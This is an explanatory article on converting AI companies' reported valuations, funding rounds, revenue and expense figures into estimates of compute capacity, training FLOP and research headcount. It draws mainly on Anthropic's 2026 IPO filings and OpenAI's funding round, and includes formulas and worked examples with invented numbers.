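# Converting AI companies' reported investment and valuation figures into compute and talent estimates

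## What the reported figures measure

News about the companies that develop large AI models is mostly about money: a company's valuation, how much it has raised, what it earns and spends, and what it has committed to pay for computing in later years. People who forecast AI progress need to know how many chips a company can run, how much of that capacity goes to research and training rather than serving customers, and how many researchers it employs. Companies seldom publish these figures, so forecasters estimate them from the financial ones. These estimates can be wrong from the start if forecasters mistake a valuation or a spending commitment for money already spent.

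Forecasters take the trouble because computing and research effort are inputs to their models of AI progress. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, describes the growth of training runs, and of the computing behind research generally, as a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities. (Epoch is a research organisation that publishes data on AI chips, their owners and their users.)

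Researchers were estimating AI developers' compute before the companies' 2026 filings. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford a training run big enough to produce an AI system with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. She forecast what the best-funded project would be willing to spend on one run, then multiplied that by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic a chip performs) that a dollar would buy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, started from the supply of chips instead. It projected a tenfold rise in the world's stock between March 2025 and December 2027, then divided the stock among owners and users. The 2026 filings provide a third starting point, reported spending. Anthropic, which develops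 the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the share prospectus summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). With that figure, an analyst no longer has to estimate what Anthropic was willing to spend in those six months, but still has to estimate how many chips the money rented and what they were used for.

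### Six kinds of figure

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody pays that total. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, but the company received money only for the new shares it sold.

Money raised is a cumulative total up to some date. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it then held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Most of the money from investors was therefore still unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, concludes that the company has spent very little money, which is true of investors' money but not of its total spending. The gap between money raised and money held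 is about $9.4 billion, while the compute bill for 2025 and the first half of 2026 alone was more than $16 billion. Anthropic paid many of its bills from revenue, so neither the amount raised nor the gap measures its spending on chips.

A revenue run rate is an annual figure extrapolated from a month or a quarter of revenue. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Its actual revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was $35 billion. Both figures are correct, and both measure revenue rather than spending. They differ by a factor of more than two because the company is growing so fast.

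Expenses are a flow over a stated period, and some involve no payment. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion. Hindustan Times explains that $72.4 billion of this reflected the rising value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, because the amount the company owed on paper increased with its valuation. The operating loss was $693 million. Treating the net loss as the compute bill would overstate compute spending about ninefold.

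Capital expenditure, or capex, is also a yearly flow, but it adds to a stock of lasting equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that worldwide AI capex is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Chips account for only part of such sums. Servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes about its own price data. Adding one company's capex to another's expenses can also count the same hardware twice. If a cloud company buys chips and rents them to an AI developer, the purchase appears in the cloud company's capex and the rent in the developer's expenses.

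Purchase commitments measure promised future spending. Anthropic's commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the November version of its prospectus. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this, about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027, and that much of the rest stretches to 2045. About half falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), which also reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Because the $900.9 billion is spread over about two decades, it is not comparable to another company's annual budget.

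### The quantities a forecaster wants

AI companies run chips of many makes and ages, so a plain count of chips means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, divides by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

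SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The peak of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as high, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

H100e leaves out several things that affect performance, including memory and the links between chips. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 and so the same H100e value, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference (running a trained model to answer requests), according to the think tank IFP. The gap between a chip's H100e value and its usefulness is likely to widen with newer hardware, since peak speed doubles about every 2.3 years and memory capacity only about every four, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Large training runs also depend on the links between thousands of chips, but a well-connected cluster has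 the same H100e value as a badly connected one with the same chips.

Number format usually makes less difference. A chip can generally process twice as many numbers in the same time if they are half as wide, so the ratio between two chips is the same at any width. But Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have hardware for 4-bit numbers and the H100 doesn't, so a Blackwell chip serving models in 4-bit format provides more compute than its H100e value indicates.

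*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that peak speeds are theoretical maximums and become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. This seems a more serious problem for Anthropic, which rents Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, than for a company whose chips all come from one maker. Epoch AI accepts that H100e is an imperfect proxy but still considers operations per second the most useful measure.

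Capacity can also be expressed in gigawatts of IT power, the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other facility loads. A reported gigawatt figure may instead cover the whole data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so dividing a site's power by the rating of one chip gives about double the true number of chips. Computing capacity can also grow faster than power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year.

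The size of a training run is a total amount of work, in FLOP, and it depends on how long the chips run as well as how fast they are:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that hardware achieves in practice. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that datasheet speeds assume a perfectly balanced workload, which is rare.

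The last quantity to estimate is research staff, but the published number is usually total headcount. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across the whole company in September 2026, according to thezvi, who takes the figure from the prospectus.

### Capacity, use and ownership

H100e measures capacity at a date. A year's compute bill pays for use over a year. For a company of constant size the distinction would hardly matter, but these companies are not of constant size. If capacity grows smoothly by a factor g over a year, the average over the year, as a fraction of the level at the end, is

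(1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

Dividing a company's yearly compute bill by the yearly price of a chip gives the average number of chips it used during the year. If the company quadruples its capacity over the year at a constant growth rate, that average is 0.54 times its year-end number, so it finishes the year with nearly twice as many chips as the average.

OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 may be an example. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic's year-end capacity was around 70% of its own. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards December, as Epoch AI suggests it may have. Cheaper chips would also help explain the difference, as would an error in OpenAI's estimate of its rival.

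Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation by then; if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

The chips an AI company owns can differ considerably from the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their AI laboratories get only part of them, and the rest is used for cloud customers or for selecting what appears in people's feeds. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI counts rented capacity of this kind under the provider in its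 ownership data and under the developer in its usage data.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its cloud customers. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but doesn't control the hardware, so it is unclear whether those machines should count as OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound.

### From money to chips and to people

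Two chains of conversion connect the reported figures to the quantities that forecasters want:

- money → compute bill → chips → research compute
- money → pay → researchers

An example with invented numbers shows how much smaller the headline figure becomes when it is converted into compute and talent estimates. Investors value a company at $200 billion after a funding round that raises $20 billion. The company has no revenue and spends the $20 billion evenly over two years. Each year, it spends 60% of its budget on compute and 20% on pay. Renting one H100e costs $20,000 a year. Half the compute goes to research and training. The largest single part of that half is the final training run, which produces the released model and uses 100,000 H100e for three months.

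| Figure (all invented) | Sum | H100e it would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $200 billion | 10,000,000 |
| Money raised | $20 billion | 1,000,000 |
| One year's spending | $10 billion | 500,000 |
| Compute bill | $6 billion | 300,000 |
| Research compute | $3 billion | 150,000 |
| Final training run | $0.5 billion | 25,000 |

Converting the valuation directly into compute would give 67 times the company's real research compute. At 30% utilisation, the final run uses about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The 300,000 H100e in the fourth row is an average for the year. If the company quadruples its capacity during the year, it will have about 550,000 H100e at the end.

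The company's pay for the year totals $2 billion. If half goes to research departments and a researcher costs $1 million a year, the company employs 1,000 researchers.

Uncertainties in the inputs multiply. A forecaster who starts from the money raised has to estimate how fast the company will spend it, what share goes to compute, what a chip costs and what share of the chips is used for research. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5, and all four errors push the result in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of about five. A forecaster who starts from a reported compute bill has to estimate only the chip price and the research share, which reduces the worst case to a factor of 2.25.

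## From a valuation or funding round to money that can be spent

A funding round sets a price for the new shares a company sells, and the headline valuation applies that price to all the company's shares.

post-money valuation = price per share × number of shares after the round

pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money

dilution = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Dilution is the fraction of the company that the new investors receive. Suppose a start-up has 90 million shares and sells 10 million more at $10 each. Its post-money valuation is $1 billion, its pre-money valuation is $900 million and the dilution is 10%. The company has $100 million more to spend.

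### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a valuation at that price of about $1.1 trillion for the shares already issued, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also counts the shares that stock options and restricted stock would create. Dividing each by $83 gives roughly 13 billion and 18 billion shares.

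Both valuations are legitimate, but comparing one company's diluted figure with another's undiluted one can produce an error of more than a third. The diluted figure is also a little high, because a simple share count ignores the exercise price that option holders must pay the company for their shares. Anthropic's diluted figure also includes 846,840,960 shares that, according to Mint, the company issued to its own public benefit subsidiary. At $83 each, those are worth about $70 billion, which is more than Anthropic raised in its last private round.

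When Anthropic (2026) announced the price, it was offering 956,351,354 new shares, and existing holders were offering another 23,648,646. The underwriters (the banks that ran the sale) also had an option to buy 147 million more from the company, and Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed that they had bought them all. Seven companies bought a further 313,253,007 non-voting shares in a private placement at the same price.

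| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the base offering | 956.4 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Underwriters' option | 147.0 | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313.3 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 23.6 | $2.0 billion | The holders |

Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before the banks' fees. That is 7.8% of the fully diluted valuation, or 10.7% of the valuation on issued shares. The widely reported $81.3 billion leaves out the option and the private placement but includes the holders' sales, so it does not measure what the company received. Those holders were the seven founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each was selling 3,378,378 shares, and seven times that is exactly the holders' total.

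The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to The Paypers, which puts the closing valuation at $1.3 trillion on outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted. The close was $14.17 above the sale price, which on about 18 billion shares adds roughly $256 billion to the valuation, more than twice what the sale raised. Anthropic received none of that increase, because investors were by then trading with one another. Had it sold the same new shares at $97.17, it would have collected about $20 billion more.

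A higher valuation doesn't necessarily mean a larger share sale. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.765 trillion, above Anthropic's offer valuation, and raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with its underwriters' option, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The larger amount is about 4.9% of SpaceX's valuation.

A company's valuation also grows when it issues shares, even if the share price stays the same. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the share prices in Anthropic's earlier rounds, adjusted for a ten-for-one split. Dividing the valuation in each round by the share price gives the number of shares.

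| Date | Price per share | Valuation | Implied shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | 13.0 billion |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | 14.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion | 16.4 billion |
| November 2026 | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |

The valuation rose about 8.2-fold over these fourteen months, but the share price rose only 5.9-fold. The share price increase better reflects how much investors raised their opinion of the company.

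### Shares with different rights

Shares in a private company usually aren't all worth the same, but multiplying the latest price by the total number of shares assumes they are. Investors in a funding round normally buy preferred shares. If the company sells for a low price, these entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything.

Suppose the start-up from the beginning of this section will later sell for either $1.5 billion or $50 million, with equal chances. If it sells for $1.5 billion, the new investors convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones and take 10%, or $150 million. If it sells for $50 million, they take all of it. On average they get $100 million, which is what they paid, so (ignoring interest) $10 a share was a fair price. But the average value of the company is $775 million rather than $1 billion, and an ordinary share is worth $7.50.

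In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev did a more elaborate version of this calculation for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of share from the companies' legal filings. Their model is similar to those used for pricing options. It assumes that a company's value moves at random until the company is sold, goes public or fails, and calculates what each class of share would then receive. They used it to find the company value at which the latest investors had paid a fair price.

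Reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's value, and 14 of the companies were reported at more than double it. The gap was larger for ordinary shares, at 56%. Almost half of the unicorns (65 of 135) fell below $1 billion once the model accounted for the special terms. Some of these terms strongly favored the latest investors. In 15% of the companies they had a guaranteed return if the company listed, in 24% they could block a listing at a low price, and in 30% they ranked ahead of every other investor.

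The payments company Square is their best-known case. It raised money in 2014 at a valuation of $6 billion, compared with $2.2 billion in the model. Investors in that round paid $15.46 a share, and Square promised them at least $18.56 a share if it went public. A year later it listed at $9 a share and had to give them extra shares to make up the difference.

There are reasonable objections to the 48%. The model assumes that the latest investors paid a fair price, so it can detect differences in value between classes of share but not a price that is too high or too low for all of them. Its result also depends on how volatile the companies are, which nobody can observe directly while they are private. Investors' protections are worth most when a company is likely to fail, but even then investors often give some of them up to keep the company alive. Many venture capitalists would add that a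 post-money valuation was only ever meant as a convention for stating a price, not as an appraisal. This seems right, but it supports Gornall and Strebulaev's warning against reading the valuation as an appraisal.

A private company's valuation can also be too low, because its shares are hard to sell and people pay less for them as a result. Anthropic's board valued its shares at about $71.43 at the end of September 2026, including a discount for this reason, according to a figure Protos derived from a footnote in the prospectus. People who bought in May at $58.90 paid well below the later public price. Taking a standard 48% off an AI company's valuation would therefore be a mistake. That average comes from much smaller companies in an earlier period, and the right correction depends on the terms of the particular round. Most of the problem goes away once a company lists, since preferred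 shares normally convert into ordinary shares, which then have a public price.

The correction has a limited effect on compute estimates, because a company that raised $100 million has $100 million whether the rest of its shares are worth $900 million or $675 million.

### Deductions from a headline round

The reported size of a round is much closer to a budget than the valuation is, but the company may receive less than that amount in cash, or may not receive all of it soon.

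OpenAI's early 2026 round is the largest private example. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March, further investors had brought the total to $122 billion and the post-money valuation to $852 billion. New investors were to receive about 14% of the company.

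Even copying these figures takes some care. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports the same $122 billion round, but its headline uses Singapore dollars. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* gives the February valuation as $730 billion, "or $840bn fully diluted". The $840 billion is the $730 billion plus the $110 billion that OpenAI was then raising, so it is the post-money valuation, and the difference does not come from options or restricted stock.

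Verdict also accurately calls the $122 billion "committed capital". Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first. According to The Straits Times, its other $35 billion was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at a human level. No more than $87 billion was free of those conditions at closing, so a forecaster who treated all $122 billion as available would have overestimated the available money by at least 40%.

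Excluding the $35 billion altogether would also soon have proved wrong. Amazon paid $13.7 billion of it in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion in July, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports from Amazon's filing. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. The Greek outlet LiFO's *Amazon*, citing the Financial Times, reports that neither condition had been met. An investor can evidently waive its own conditions. It seems best to weight a conditional tranche by its probability of arriving by the date in question, and to revise that probability when the investor next files accounts. By 30 June 2026, OpenAI could have received at most $100.7 billion from this round, assuming that every investor except Amazon had paid in full.

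Investors sometimes pay in cloud credit or chips instead of cash. An analyst can add these payments directly to the compute estimate, but the company can't use them for salaries, and their value depends on the prices the supplier applies to them. If a large customer would normally negotiate a 30% discount, $10 billion of credit at list prices buys only as much computing as $7 billion in cash. An analyst who counts the credit as money raised, converts that money into chips and then adds the promised chips separately would count the same hardware twice.

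Some rounds raise little or no money for the company because existing shareholders are selling their shares. Stripe, a payments company, raised $6.5 billion in 2023 that it said it didn't need. According to Fortune (2026), the purpose was to let employees cash out and pay their tax bills. Anthropic arranged a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and its chief executive was among the sellers. The offer used the price from the February round, and within two months investors were paying more than twice as much for new shares. A valuation taken from a tender offer can therefore be out of date as well as irrelevant to the company's budget.

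Convertible notes cause a different mistake because the company gets the cash when it sells the notes, before they turn into shares. Conversion increases the share count but brings in no new money, so adding converted notes to the round in which they convert counts the cash a second time.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon's investments in Anthropic include convertible notes and a conditional tranche. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of other companies' filings, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) interprets Amazon's disclosure as an $8 billion investment in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone, which would place more than two years of funding in one quarter. Some of the notes converted to non-voting preferred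 stock in early 2026, which brought Anthropic no new cash.

In the second quarter Amazon paid $10 billion in new money for more preferred stock, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. LiFO reports that Amazon has now paid $18 billion of a commitment of up to $33 billion. The other $15 billion is a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity. It expires 30 months after a listing, or in about May 2029. If Amazon's data centres run late, some of the money may be late too, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a reserve for buying capacity elsewhere in the meantime.

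| Amazon and Anthropic | Amount | Cash to Anthropic by 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes, 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Conversion of notes into stock, 2026 | Part of the same $8 billion | None |
| Preferred stock, second quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Facility tied to delivery of computing | $15 billion | None |
| Rise in the value of Amazon's stock, second quarter of 2026 | $50.5 billion | None |

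The last row, from AllMind, is a gain in Amazon's accounts five times as large as the cash Amazon paid in the same quarter. Articles about the size of Amazon's "stake" are usually about gains like this one.

Google's money also came partly as convertible debt, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). In November Google bought shares again in the private placement, alongside AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic's closing statement gives only the $26 billion total for all seven companies, so it doesn't show how much came from Google. Several of the seven also sell chips or computing to Anthropic, and some of the cash will return to them as payment.

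### Money raised and money held

The next step after these deductions is to check how much of the money the company has used. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised. The company never planned to spend these balances at once, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that they earned more than $1 billion in interest during the half-year.

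It would be easy to conclude from this that Anthropic hardly touches its investors' money. The date has a lot to do with it. Six months earlier the company had held only $20.28 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The change in a company's cash follows from a simple identity:

cash at end = cash at start + money from investors + money from customers − money spent

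Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew by $111.4 billion in the half-year. thezvi puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion, so at least $107 billion or so must have come from investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May, about a month before the date of the accounts, that one round alone had brought in $65 billion. This implies that the company had raised no more than about $34 billion by the end of 2025, of which it had used around $13 billion, or 40%. By June, the share it appears to have used had fallen to 7%, mostly because so much of the money had arrived recently.

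The share sale in November added $117.6 billion, which with the June balance makes about $249 billion, before fees and excluding whatever the company earned or spent in between. Khaleej Times reports computing costs of $5 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic has commitments of $70.7 billion falling due in the year to September 2027 alone, so the third-quarter rate, at which the money would last more than twelve years, is no basis for a forecast. Muppidi and Hirsch take the decision to raise still more as a sign of how aggressively the company is spending. But it had spent so little of the money by June that plans for aggressive spending would explain the decision better.

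Cash probably did not limit Anthropic's compute in the second half of 2026, but supply may have. According to the company's filing, its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If they can't get that financing, capacity that Anthropic has already contracted for may arrive late or not at all. A forecaster who converts the whole cash balance into chips therefore assumes that enough chips are available to rent.

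### What a high valuation makes possible

A valuation indicates how much of itself a company must sell to raise more money. A company that raises $50 billion gives up 21% of itself at a pre-money valuation of $183 billion, but only 3.2% at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI sold about 14% of the company to raise $122 billion in early 2026. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which diluted its shareholders by less than 1%. Raising $122 billion again at that valuation would have diluted them by about 9%.

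This assumes that investors would buy the larger amount at the same price, which no valuation can guarantee. An actual sale is better evidence. Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but ended up offering 980 million at $83, as Oreskovic reports, so demand exceeded what the original plan needed.

Such demand can weaken quickly. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers had put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing later that month, and some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. That is a drop of up to 45%, with no comparable loss of chips or researchers. When forecasting compute two or three years ahead, it is safer to test several valuations than to assume that the company can always raise money at its latest one.

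A high valuation also helps a company pay its staff, since each share given to an employee covers more of the pay. Gornall and Strebulaev's correction matters most for staff pay at private companies, because employees there generally hold ordinary shares, or rights to them, with none of the investors' protections. After June 2026, Anthropic's board approved grants of about 91 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time. They were worth $5.8 billion, or roughly half a percent of the company. At the September 2025 share price, grants worth $5.8 billion would have taken about 410 million shares, or 3% of the company at the time.

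## Finding the compute bill in a company's accounts

A company's cash limits how much it can spend on compute. Its income statement lists revenue and expenses for a period, including compute spending, but rarely gives compute its own line. An analyst usually has to extract the figure from lines that accountants designed for other purposes.

Anthropic's compute bill is easier to find than most companies' because Anthropic reports a total for compute and infrastructure alongside the usual line items. The figures here come from journalists' and analysts' coverage of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and of an amendment filed a week later.

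### Where compute appears

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the product its customers pay for. At an AI developer this is mostly inference for paying users, though it may also include customer support and payment fees. Research and development (R&D) covers experiments, training and researchers' pay. Sales and marketing covers advertising, sales staff and, at Anthropic, the fees that cloud companies keep when they resell its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), compute costs appear in all three lines. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them.

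Some inference spending falls outside cost of revenue, so using that line as the total will understate a company's inference bill. Free users bring in no revenue, so a company can treat serving them as a way to attract customers and record the cost under sales and marketing. The cost of Anthropic's own use of Claude falls under R&D.

Comparing a company's gross margin with and without free users sometimes reveals what those users cost. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) put Anthropic's 2024 margin at minus 94% for paying users alone and minus 109% with free users included. Anthropic's revenue that year was $386 million, so the gap of 15 percentage points puts the cost of free users at about $58 million.

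The compute total covers more than chips. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data centre costs, equipment leases and energy bills among the company's costs. Anthropic records the expense when capacity becomes available to it, so the bill measures the capacity it had rather than how much of it the company used. The total leaves out little of Anthropic's hardware spending, because the company buys very little equipment. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports capital expenditure of only $482 million in the first half of 2026. A company that buys its own chips would instead record their cost gradually, as depreciation.

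### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the six months to June was $16.286 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating expenses were $16.98 billion. This total includes cost of revenue, which many companies exclude from "operating expenses", so their figures look smaller by comparison.

The coverage gives cost of revenue and sales and marketing expenses directly, but R&D has to be inferred. OnlyCFO calculates that moving half of R&D into cost of revenue would lower Anthropic's gross margin from about 85% to 55.5%. R&D must therefore have been about $9.7 billion, which leaves about $1.7 billion for the remaining expenses.

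| Expense line, January to June 2026 | Total | Compute within it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.38 billion | At most $2.38 billion |
| Research and development | About $9.7 billion | At least $5.93 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $3.17 billion | At most $0.64 billion |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | Probably little |
| All operating expenses | $16.98 billion | $8.95 billion |

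The limits in the last column are Tom's Hardware's estimates, on the assumption that free access to Claude belongs in sales and marketing. The $2.38 billion is a maximum because any support staff or payment fees in cost of revenue would reduce the part that is compute. The R&D figure is what remains after subtracting the other two maximums from the total:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

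So at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and no more than 27% to serving paying customers. This calculation doesn't separate the final training runs from the experiments.

The maximum cost for free users may be much too high. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, and marketing and advertising costs rose by $273 million. These two increases account for all but about $0.2 billion of the sales and marketing line. If Anthropic books free use in that line but doesn't count it as marketing, free users cost it at most about $0.2 billion.

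Internal use is harder to estimate and probably matters more. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude at list prices exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based compensation, for the first time. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September (Rai, 2026, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so list prices are far above cost.

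If personnel cost $150 million in April (an invented figure), internal use worth the same amount would have cost about $22 million, or roughly 1% of a month's compute. Growing 250-fold in eight months means doubling every month. At that pace, internal use would have been worth $4.7 billion in September and cost about $0.7 billion, around a fifth of the average monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Growth was surely even slower than this, and Anthropic's internal workloads may cost more or less to run than its customers' do. But much of the R&D line could be inference, with Claude writing code and running experiments, so an analyst shouldn't assume that it is nearly all training.

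Neither gross margin nor revenue gives a good estimate of the compute bill. An analyst who knew just Anthropic's revenue and gross margin could recover only the $2.38 billion, about a quarter of the total. Scaling up from revenue would have given too high a figure. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and earned $1.16 billion in revenue, a ratio of about two to one. Applying that ratio to revenue a year later would have implied a bill of $32.6 billion, more than three times the real one.

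Even with high gross margins, Anthropic has to keep training new models to keep its revenue. OnlyCFO points out that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. The cost of developing their replacements is in R&D.

### The bill by quarter

Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, $18.808 billion for the first nine months of that year, and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting these totals from one another gives most of the quarterly bills. The second quarter's reported revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute is used to split the bill between the first two quarters of 2026.

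| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | $0.67 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.95 billion | $2.04 billion | $0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | $3.39 billion | $4.73 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $5.56 billion | $11.56 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | $1.72 |

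Anthropic's compute bill grew 4.8-fold in a year, so the choice of period makes a large difference to an estimate of its current capacity. The bill for the twelve months to September was $21.8 billion, but the last quarter's bill multiplied by four is $39.5 billion.

Spending in the third quarter grew faster than capacity did. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic obtained $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. If the short-term price was 1.5 times the multi-year price (an invented ratio), the $5 billion bought as much capacity as $3.3 billion would have at the multi-year price. Applying the multi-year price to all of the quarter's spending would then overestimate capacity by about 20%. The quarter's other $4.9 billion of spending is less than the entire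 second-quarter bill, so Anthropic was probably already renting some short-term capacity in the spring.

Khaleej Times gave this $5 billion as the quarter's computing costs, but it is only about half the true figure. At the full rate, the roughly $249 billion Anthropic had after its share sale would cover a little over six years of compute, not the twelve that $5 billion a quarter implies.

### Losses that bought nothing

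Anthropic's large net loss for the first half of 2026 came mostly from its convertible notes, because the company records them at their current value.

Suppose a company's shares cost $10, and an investor lends it $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares. The price then rises to $50. The investor can now exchange the note for shares worth $5 billion, so the company's accounts show a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion. The company has paid no cash for this loss, and it still has whatever the original $1 billion bought. When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

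At Anthropic, this revaluation and smaller changes in similar instruments came to $72.4 billion in the half-year. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, call it a one-time charge, but Hindustan Times lists similar charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. There was another in the third quarter of 2026.

| Anthropic's losses | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
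|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Revaluation of notes and similar instruments | $34.3 billion | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
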